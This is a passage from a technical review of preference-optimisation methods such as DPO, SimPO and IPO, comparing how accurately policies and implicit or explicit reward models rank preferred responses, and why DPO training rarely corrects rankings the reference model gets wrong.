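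This figure is more reliable than any single score in the 2024 survey. With so many pairs, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, and SimPO's standard recipe trains on UltraFeedback, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain much of the error. However, SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token, while Yuan and colleagues measured the total. The model may therefore rank some of the 45% of pairs counted as wrong correctly by the average.

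In a separate experiment, they trained the same SFT model with different objectives and compared raw ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. DPO reached 55.9%. Adding a small SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, brought it to 56.3%. Their own method, HyPO, reached 60.4%. HyPO is the same as DPO except on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, where it treats the reference model as neutral. The choice of objective therefore affects ranking accuracy, but HyPO, which was designed for this problem, added only 4.5 points over DPO and still ranked about two in five pairs wrongly.

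Other researchers report much higher scores on the same dataset. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models with DPO, SimPO and their own method, also called AMaPO. The method builds on SimPO and puts more weight on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The researchers tested the models on pairs from the training distribution, on new prompts, on responses from new models, and on responses from new models to new prompts.

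| Method | Lowest score on UltraFeedback pairs | Highest score on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 87.3% |
| SimPO | 75.9% | 95.7% |
| AMaPO | 76.9% | 96.5% |

All of these scores are above 60%, but the three sets with new prompts or new models are easier tests. For those sets, Deng and colleagues compared only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which leaves out the close calls. This probably explains why their models score higher on new prompts than on pairs from the training distribution. For instance, the Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO from the SFT checkpoint scored 64.7% on the training distribution and 76.2% on new prompts.

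The scoring rule may also matter. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's own probabilities, but they use length-normalized probabilities for SimPO and AMaPO, and it is unclear which they used for DPO. These results therefore don't contradict the 45% error rate, which comes from raw probabilities on ordinary pairs.

The same models did much worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences between responses. Average accuracy was 53% to 56% for DPO, 55% to 57% for SimPO and 56% to 59% for AMaPO. Accuracy depended heavily on style. When the better response also had the better style, the DPO models were right about 90% of the time. They scored 55% to 59% when the two styles were equally good, and only 13% to 19% when the better response had the worse style. The AMaPO models scored 16% to 25% in that last case, so even they ranked the worse response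 higher at least three quarters of the time.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Across the methods that Deng and colleagues compared, it was 56% to 70% on chat, but only 54% to 56% on mathematics and 51% to 54% on code. They remark that SFT models sometimes perform well, but they don't list scores from before preference training alongside these, so it is hard to tell how much of any score is due to that training.

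### Starting models and newer models

Haldar and colleagues include the starting models. They had five instruction-tuned models of varying ability answer UltraFeedback prompts, ranked the answers with a reward model, and kept only prompts where answers next to each other in the ranking had clearly different rewards. This left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. They then trained pretrained models without an SFT stage and measured length-normalized accuracy on all ten pairs of the five answers to each prompt.

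| Model | Before training | After PL-DPO | After the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.6% | – | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.6% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 68.5% | 70.0% |

PL-DPO is a version of DPO that learns from a full ranking instead of a single pair. Haldar and colleagues developed the best method in each row. Training raised ranking accuracy in every case. The figures are averages over five runs that differed very little, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance in a particular run.

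The starting model still mattered more than the training. Before preference tuning, the 7B model already scored at least 11 points above both smaller models, and PL-DPO then added only 0.6 points. Part of the reason may be the small training set, since 1,675 prompts is a tiny fraction of what was used to train Zephyr or Tulu 2. The larger gains at 0.5B and 1.5B may also be partly due to the test prompts coming from the same source as the training prompts, and to the filter having removed the ambiguous cases.

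The 7B model's high starting score also shows that language models can exceed 60%. Like the pretrained models on Synthetic Instruct, it did so without preference training, on data where one answer was clearly better than the other. The reward model's labels may also be easier for a language model to match than human votes.

Few measurements cover newer models. The studies by Yuan, Deng, Haldar and their colleagues date from 2025 and 2026, but they scored small open models released in 2023 and 2024. Outsiders can compute ranking accuracy only if they can obtain a model's probabilities for text it didn't generate, which usually requires the weights. Ranking accuracy on these datasets is essentially unknown for the leading commercial assistants of 2026.

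## Accuracy when the model is scored as a reward model

DPO trains a policy's implicit rewards, not its raw probabilities, so using the policy as a reward model is a fairer test of what it has learned. Computing the implicit reward of a response requires running both the DPO policy and its reference model on it. The response with the higher implicit reward counts as the better one.

In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels the better ones, and training continues on the resulting pairs. If implicit rewards were accurate enough, they could replace the separate reward model.

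### Results on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) used preference pairs to test more than 80 reward models, including many chat models trained with DPO. The table below gives accuracy in per cent for two explicit reward models and three DPO models.

| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older preference datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
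| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling RM 34B | Explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | DPO | 71.8 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | DPO | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |

The DPO models do as well as the explicit reward models on Chat, but many of those pairs are easy. Some compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Chat Hard includes pairs in which the worse response looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. On one group of such pairs, Tulu 2 DPO 13B chose correctly only 25% of the time. Explicit reward models also scored poorly on that group, with Starling RM 34B at 39%.

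The last column averages four older datasets of human preferences, including the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a selection from SHP. The DPO models score close to chance on these datasets, while the explicit models in the table score slightly above 70%. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between raters is known to limit accuracy on such data to between 60% and 70%. Since the explicit models exceed that range, the limit is only approximate for this mix of datasets. Some explicit reward models had trained on data from the same sources, but the Starling models had not.

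*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most sections, a model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The 21 top models the paper lists are all dedicated reward models or language models acting as judges, and none is a DPO model scored by its implicit reward. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1%.

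### The same data with two kinds of reward

Leaderboards compare models with different training data, so they can't isolate the effect of how a model computes its reward. Controlled comparisons have produced conflicting results. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit reward fitted its training pairs about as well as an explicit reward model, but generalized less well. Its accuracy was 3% lower on average, and 7% lower at worst, across five test settings that differed from the training data.

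*RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, reports that DPO models ordered more of the benchmark's pairs correctly than explicit reward models trained on the same four datasets. The explicit models scored between 52% and 60%.

Razin and colleagues found that whether an explicit or an implicit reward model is more accurate depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They started from six instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one as both an explicit and an implicit reward model, using the same pairs and the same loss. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset for testing reward models. Both kinds of model ordered over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so any gap between them on new pairs comes from generalization.

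The next table gives accuracy in per cent on sets of 200 test pairs, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each. GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases and translations.

| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
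| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was about 11 points more accurate than the implicit one on new pairs from the same dataset, and it did better in all 18 matched comparisons. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The chat results support this only weakly, because paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, and translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit model's. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that even ordinary test pairs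 involve a change of wording, since new responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

The mathematics results are much stronger evidence. Both kinds of model scored 97% on new RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have a different form, the explicit model scored 98.8%, but the implicit one scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

Implicit rewards did better than explicit reward models when the subject changed. Those trained on UltraFeedback beat the explicit models by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 8 points on code, and matched them on RewardMATH. Their average accuracy across the three tests was 72.0%, compared with 62.1% for the explicit models.

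It's unclear why, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. The implicit reward was far more accurate on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%), so mathematical judgment is unlikely to be the reason. Each mathematics pair contains a human reference solution and a faulty one from a language model, so a reward might rank them by style alone. In many of the code pairs, the two responses differ by only one or two tokens, which may favor a reward that depends heavily on particular tokens.

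### Why particular tokens matter

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response. For an explicit reward model, if one holds the network's internal representations fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

Here h_new, h_w and h_l represent the other response, the preferred response and the rejected response, each together with its prompt. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations even if they share no words, so a gain for one also produces a gain for the other.

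An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. Suppose the preferred response in a training pair begins with "Yes", where "Certainly" would have fitted just as well. Making "Yes" more probable takes probability away from "Certainly", so a response that means the same thing can lose reward. In the full calculation, this effect is strongest when each token is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

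An exact result holds in the simplest case, where every response is a single token and training changes only the output weights, which turn the internal representation into a score for each token. The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the scores of its two tokens, so training doesn't change the weights of a token that is absent from the training pairs. For two such tokens, the difference in log-probability doesn't change, so the policy ranks them as before and their implicit rewards remain tied. Accuracy on these pairs is therefore 50%, counting a tie as half correct. An explicit reward model can still order the two tokens correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

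Real responses are longer, and real training also changes the representations. To test whether the effect still occurs under these conditions, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The preferred responses were short sentences ending in "yes" or "sure", and the rejected ones ended in "no" or "never". Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on these responses, even with new prompts. When the researchers substituted paraphrases ending in words such as "certainly" and "nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. After training, the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new. This is an extreme case, since the training set had only four versions of each answer.

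In a third kind of reward model, the reward is the probability that the language model assigns to the token "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. After training on UltraFeedback, this version scored 71.4% on new pairs and 66.7% on paraphrased ones, compared with 64.6% and 57.9% for the implicit reward. Token probabilities can therefore make a good reward when the token is a verdict on the response. The implicit reward is weaker because it uses the probabilities of the response's own words.

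Razin and colleagues tested other explanations. An explicit reward model that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens, instead of using only the last token's, behaved like the standard one. An experiment with graph problems is evidence against the idea that implicit reward models do worse because they must also learn to write good responses.

### Measurements from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li had language models write four responses in clearly different styles, such as one terse and formal and another long and casual. For each response, they generated a prompt that makes it the best choice, plus two rewordings of that prompt.

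This design removes the influence of response length, which distorts many other preference datasets. Each response is the right answer for one set of prompts and a wrong answer for the other three, so a model that ignored the prompt, for example by always favouring the shorter response, would score exactly 50% on pairs.

| Model | Type | Pairs ordered correctly | Best of four found |
|---|---|---|---|
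| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | DPO | 54.5% | 29.9% |

Skywork's model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 configurations tested. The two Tulu 3 models offer a fairer comparison because they share the same underlying language model, and the explicit reward model beats the DPO model by about seven points. The DPO model gave the same order of all four responses for all three wordings of a prompt 58.8% of the time, slightly more often than Skywork's model (58.0%), so unstable judgments don't explain its low score. The prompts and responses are all AI-written, so the scores might differ with text from real users.

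Zhou and Li also scored Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by its own token log-probabilities, with no reference model, and it ordered 61.3% of pairs correctly. This measure is close to ranking accuracy, except that each token counts 7% less than the one before it. The fiftieth token has about 3% of the first token's weight, so a response's length has little effect on its score. The comparison with Tulu 3 isn't controlled, but a plausible reason for Qwen's higher accuracy is that a language model already gives more probability to text that fits the prompt, and an implicit reward subtracts the reference model's share of that signal.

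A second study from 2026, *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues), used clicks instead of opinions to train a model that plans video advertisements for TikTok. The model first chooses editing strategies and then drafts the video. Users saw 12 versions for each product, and each training pair contained the plan with the highest click-through rate and the plan with the lowest. After DPO, average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 50.2% to 57.4%.

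However, the two figures measure different things, because Bu and colleagues scored the SFT model by its total log-probabilities and the DPO model by its implicit rewards. The rise of seven points is therefore not a gain in ranking accuracy, and the DPO model's own probabilities may order the pairs no better than before. The 57.4% is still informative because it exceeds the 50% expected by chance by more than the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points per stage with 5,000 validation pairs. Clicks are also hard to predict. A dedicated reward model that used the finished video, its sound and its captions reached only 60.9% on similar data.

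### How much the scoring rule explains

*RM-Bench* gives the most direct estimate of the reference model's effect, because it scores the same DPO models with and without it. Without the reference model, the score depends only on the policy's probabilities, as in ranking accuracy, and the models got between 45% and 54%. They beat the explicit reward models when the reference model was included. If that holds for each of the four training datasets, including the reference model raised accuracy by at least 3 points for the models trained on StackExchange and at least 9 for those trained on Nectar, another preference dataset.

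A rough comparison across studies of UltraFeedback gives a similar figure. Yuan and colleagues measured a raw ranking accuracy of 55.9% after DPO, while Razin and colleagues measured 64.6% for implicit rewards and 75.2% for explicit reward models. The scoring rule would then account for about 9 points of the gap, and the weaker generalization of implicit rewards for another 11. These numbers are only indicative because the studies used different models and very different amounts of training data.

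The scoring rule explains why raw scores fall below chance on the older human preference datasets, but it explains little else about the low accuracy. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, Tulu 2 DPO 7B scored 46% to 47% on the HH-RLHF test split and 23% to 24% on SHP when scored by total probability. In RewardBench, its implicit rewards averaged 47.7% over the four older datasets. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels much of the penalty for length, since both models give longer responses lower totals, but accuracy is still no better than guessing. Starling RM 34B, which had not trained on those datasets, scored 71.4%. Size alone can't explain the difference, because a model from the same family as Tulu 2 DPO 7B and ten times its size reached only 52.8% by implicit reward.

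Removing the reference model from training doesn't close the gap with explicit reward models either. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with the response's log-probability as the whole reward, which makes reward accuracy and raw ranking accuracy the same. Like the standard implicit reward, the resulting model was less accurate than the explicit reward model on new and paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs.

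## The highest accuracy the training objective allows

RLHF and DPO both keep the policy close to the reference model, so when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, even perfect training may leave the pair in the wrong order. Low ranking accuracy might therefore result from the objective rather than a failure to optimise it. To check, Chen and colleagues worked out how a perfectly trained policy would rank each pair. They call its score the idealized ranking accuracy. The alignment gap is the difference between that score and a real model's ranking accuracy.

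### Deriving the perfect optimum

Let r_w and r_l be the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and let α be the true share of raters who prefer y_w. Bradley-Terry gives α = σ(r_w − r_l) and 1 − α = σ(r_l − r_w). Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = e^{\,r_w - r_l}$$

The derivation also needs the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues find it by dividing the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and then rewriting the result as a KL divergence. For one prompt,

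$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big] \;=\; \min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] - \log Z(x)$$

where π* is the reference model with each probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

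Taking the ratio of π* for the two responses cancels Z(x) and leaves the reference model's ratio times e^((r_w − r_l)/β). Substituting the odds from the first equation gives Theorem 3.1 of the paper by Chen and colleagues:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO leads to the same place. If the data contain the true vote shares, the expected loss on a pair with reward margin m is −α log σ(m) − (1 − α) log σ(−m). (The published proof omits the minus signs, which doesn't affect the result.) The slope of this loss is σ(m) − α, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = α, or m = log(α/(1 − α)). The margin also equals β(Δ_θ + c), where Δ_θ is the policy's log-ratio and c is the reference log-ratio. At the optimum, then,

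$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c$$

which is the theorem in logarithms.

### How large an error the optimum can overturn

The optimum ranks the pair correctly when c is smaller than log(α/(1 − α))/β. If three quarters of raters prefer the chosen response, the odds are 3 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.10. With β = 0.1, the optimum can then correct a reference error of up to 11 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of about 2.72). The reference model could make the rejected response 59,000 times as probable as the chosen one, and the optimum would still rank the chosen one higher. With β = 1, the limit is 1.1 nats, or a factor of three.

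The table gives the limit for the five values of β that Chen and colleagues tried. They had four raters per pair and counted a unanimous vote as a share of 0.999.

| β | Limit with a 3–1 vote | Limit with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 691 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 69 nats |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 5 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 nats |
| 10 | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At about 0.9 nats per token, as in the made-up pair used earlier, roughly 12 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by 11 nats. A perfect optimum at β = 0.1 could therefore offset about 12 extra tokens in the preferred response if the vote was 3–1, or 77 if it was unanimous.

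In that made-up pair, the reference log-ratio was 33 and the trained policy had narrowed the gap to 28. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy would narrow it to 22, so even perfect training would leave the pair in the wrong order. For perfect training to reverse the order, more than 96% of raters would have to prefer the chosen response.

### Why some pairs should stay in the wrong order

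The formula combines the reference model's ratio with the raters' odds, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. β sets how much weight the raters' odds get. A narrow majority of raters shouldn't overturn a very strong prior.

Some of the reference model's "errors" are also reasonable. In one HH-RLHF conversation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a user decides to look up a VPN service on a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." As the reference model, Pythia 2.8B assigns the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. Reversing that ranking at β = 0.1 would require raters to prefer the long reply by odds of about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.

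It would be odd to want this pair reversed, because a paragraph of advice can be worded in countless ways and the available probability is divided among them. Suppose a policy gives good advice 99% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings, and otherwise replies "You're welcome." Each piece of advice then has a probability of about one in a million, while the short reply has a probability of one in a hundred. The policy ranks every such pair incorrectly, even though 99% of its answers are good.

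With perfect training, the implicit reward margin would equal the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the chosen response. This is positive whenever a majority prefers that response, so implicit reward accuracy would be 100% however poor the reference model was. Perfect training would also keep the correct ranking of any pair that the reference model already ranks correctly, because the raters' odds can only add to the preferred response's lead.

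Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, also limits ranking accuracy. It trains the policy to move each pair's log-ratio by a fixed target amount, 1/(2τ), where τ plays a role similar to β. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's error is larger than this target, the policy ranks the pair incorrectly even when the IPO loss is zero.

### The gap on AlpacaFarm

Chen and colleagues computed the ideal on AlpacaFarm, where they could estimate α from the individual votes. They didn't know β for many models, so they computed the ideal for all five values and reported the minimum, median and maximum. A smaller β can only raise the ideal, so these should correspond to β = 10, β = 1 and β = 0.01. The figures below are percentages, and the gaps are measured to the median in percentage points.

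| Model | Normalized score | Normalized ideal (min / median / max) | Gap | Raw score | Raw ideal (min / median / max) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 | 44 | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 | 19 | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 59 |

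The gaps range from 19 to 59 points, but the lower figure comes from Gemma, whose row has problems. The two scores in that row match those of the pretrained Gemma 7B in the paper's full results (53.6% and 40.4%), not those of Gemma 7B IT (55.6% and 39.1%). Gemma's normalized ideal is also the same at β = 10 and β = 1, although the limit on correctable errors is ten times higher at β = 1. The normalized gap is 44 points for every other model.

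### Checking the ideals

The raw ideals look far too high. Zephyr's SFT model, the natural reference for Zephyr 7B DPO, ranks 41.5% of these pairs correctly by raw probability. For the ideal to reach 90% at β = 10, the SFT model would have to favour the rejected response, but by no more than a factor of two, in almost half of all pairs. One extra token often lowers a response's probability by more than that. The median of 99% is also hard to explain, because at β = 1 the optimum can offset only one or two extra tokens in the preferred response on a 3–1 vote and about eight on a unanimous one. Preferred responses tend to be longer, so many pairs should exceed those limits. The correct raw ideal at β = 1 is probably much closer to the SFT model's own score, which would make the raw gap correspondingly smaller.

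Tied votes provide another check on the ideals. When raters split two to two, the odds that one response is preferred over the other are 1, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities, whatever β is. Including tied pairs should therefore change the ideals. Chen and colleagues published a second table that includes these pairs. The models' normalized scores are 11 to 13 points lower than in the first table, but every ideal is identical, so at least one set of ideals is very likely wrong.

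The normalized ideal accuracies are numerically more plausible, since average log-probabilities per token usually differ by only a fraction of a nat. But the theorem fixes the difference between the two responses' total log-probabilities, and when their lengths differ, that difference alone doesn't determine which response has the higher average. Chen and colleagues still put length-normalized probabilities into the same formula, which in effect gives the optimum of a length-normalized version of DPO, not of the objective in the standard derivation.

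The ideal accuracy also depends on the reference model, and the code that Chen and colleagues released computes it from whichever one the user supplies. For Llama 2 and Gemma, the survey's pretrained models are at best stand-ins for the models from which preference training began.

### Estimating α from four votes

Four raters are too few to measure α well. If 75% of all raters prefer a response, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous for it about 32% of the time, and the calculation then treats a moderate preference as near certainty. If the true share is 60%, a majority of the four will favour the *other* response about 18% of the time. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues warn more generally in *ResponseRank* that agreement between raters is often a noisy and confounded measure of preference strength.

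The constant of 0.001 has a large effect on unanimous pairs, giving them odds of about 1,000 to 1 based on four people's votes. A common cautious estimate adds one imaginary vote to each side, which gives odds of 5 to 1. At β = 0.1, that lowers the limit from 69 nats to 16.

Ordinary preference data are even further from the theorem's assumptions, because most pairs have a single label. The ideal therefore describes training on better data than most developers have. Taken literally, a single vote means α = 1 and infinite odds, so the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite margin. Chen and colleagues caution against treating a single vote as unanimous preference among all raters.

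### Pairs that a network cannot adjust separately

The formula treats each pair separately. For a single pair, Bradley-Terry assumes almost nothing, because any α between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in rewards. The assumption matters when pairs share responses. If raters' preferences form a cycle, no policy can satisfy the formula for every pair in it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* examines what a model learns when real comparisons don't fit Bradley-Terry.

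A more serious objection is that the derivation assumes training can freely set the policy's probability for every response. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and changing them for one response changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest fit the network can express, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data.

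They illustrate this with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter. The policy starts by giving all three the same probability, and its parameter can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, which is the best. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, training raises the probability of the first, even when the preference data are unlimited and noise-free. A small step gives probabilities of about 37%, 30% and 33%, so the best response becomes the least likely, and two of the three possible pairs are in the wrong order. The per-pair formula would put the ideal ranking accuracy at 100%, because the reference model gives all three responses the same probability.

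A model with one parameter is an extreme case, and the analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies when β is large and the policy stays near the reference model. Large networks are much more flexible, but they also have far more responses to fit. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) likewise finds that RLHF and DPO can both recover the true optimal policy under ideal conditions, and studies how their results differ when the model can't represent that policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, without formal analysis, that the objective may then have several optima that are far apart, which would leave no single optimum to compare against.

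### What could account for the gap

The ideal is the score of a policy trained perfectly on AlpacaFarm's own pairs and votes, but developers didn't train these four models that way. Zephyr learned from GPT-4's preferences, so its 44-point gap may reflect some combination of failure to generalise to new pairs, disagreement between GPT-4 and AlpacaFarm's raters, and incomplete optimisation. The size of the gap doesn't show how much each contributes. Llama 2 7B, which has had no preference training, has a normalized score of 53.0%, almost the same as the chat model's 53.4%, so it is also about 44 points below the ideal.

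The calculation is more useful for testing whether closeness to the reference model explains the low scores. Closeness probably doesn't explain them for normalized probabilities, since the ideal accuracy is at least 86% for three of the models even at β = 10. It might for raw probabilities, because many of the errors caused by length may be too large for even the optimum to correct.

Scoring a policy on the pairs it trained on would rule out unfamiliar data as a cause of low ranking accuracy. HH-RLHF generally has only one vote per pair, so nobody can reliably compute the highest accuracy the objective allows on it, but researchers can still measure how many wrong rankings DPO corrects.

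## Why training seldom corrects a wrong ranking

In one run, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with DPO. By the time the model began to overfit, its loss had fallen steadily, but it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so a policy can lower its loss by moving a long way towards the right order without ever reaching it.

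### The loss at which a ranking flips

In terms of the two log-ratios used earlier, the DPO loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta + c)\big)$$

Δ_θ is positive when the policy gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one, and c is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Chen and colleagues states that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

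$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The function −log σ(z) falls as z rises, so the inequality holds exactly when β(Δ_θ + c) ≥ βc. Dividing by β, which is positive, and subtracting c gives Δ_θ ≥ 0, which is the definition of a correct ranking. Every step also works in reverse, so a correct ranking guarantees a loss at or below the threshold.

The table shows the thresholds for β = 0.1. DPO treats σ(β(Δ_θ + c)) as the chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, so each threshold also corresponds to a level of confidence in the label.

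| Reference log-ratio c | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Confidence in the label at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 99.995% |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any decrease in the loss keeps the ranking correct. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss must fall to 0.313 to correct the ranking when c is 10, and to 0.007 when c is 50. Beyond that, the threshold shrinks about tenfold for every 23 nats added to c. For the VPN conversation described earlier, where c is 457.6, the threshold is around 10⁻²⁰.

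Determining whether a pair is ranked correctly therefore requires both its loss and c. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.4 means the ranking is correct if c is 5 and wrong if c is 10.

A smaller β makes the loss thresholds look easier to reach, but it doesn't change how far the policy has to move to correct a ranking. At β = 0.01, a pair with c = 50 needs a loss of 0.474, and the policy still has to move 50 nats to reach it.

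The theorem is a rearrangement of the loss, so it can't show by itself that training will stop short of the threshold. Disagreement between raters is one reason to expect that it will. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer the chosen response in each pair of a dataset. A model that predicts this perfectly has an average loss of about 0.61 on new labels. To reach a loss of 0.007 on many training pairs, the model would have to be nearly certain of labels that other raters would often reverse. Its loss on new pairs would then rise, and developers usually stop training when that happens.

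IPO is the variant with a fixed target for how far each log-ratio should move. With IPO, a low enough loss also guarantees a correct ranking, but only if the reference model's error is smaller than the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that setting a separate target for each pair, based on the size of that error, could remove this limit.

### Tracking the rankings during training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using three random seeds for each model. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and Llama 2 for one because of the cost. They held back half of the test split to tune the settings and detect overfitting. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch.

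Chen and colleagues followed 1,000 random training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the pair correctly. The figure of fewer than 10% comes from one Pythia run at its lowest validation loss. DPO mostly widened the reward margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly, and some pairs went from correct to wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun. They reproduced the main results across all three model types and seeds.

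By a rough calculation, correcting fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ranked pairs raises ranking accuracy by at most about five percentage points. In a survey of existing models, the pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranked 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by total probability, which leaves about 53% wrong. The calculation assumes that the fine-tuned reference model is similar. Any pairs that training flips from right to wrong reduce the gain further.

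Which pairs the policy ranked correctly at its best checkpoint depended largely on which pairs the reference model had ranked correctly. Unfamiliar data can't explain this, because the policy had trained on these pairs. Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause, since the policy reordered many more pairs once it overfitted.

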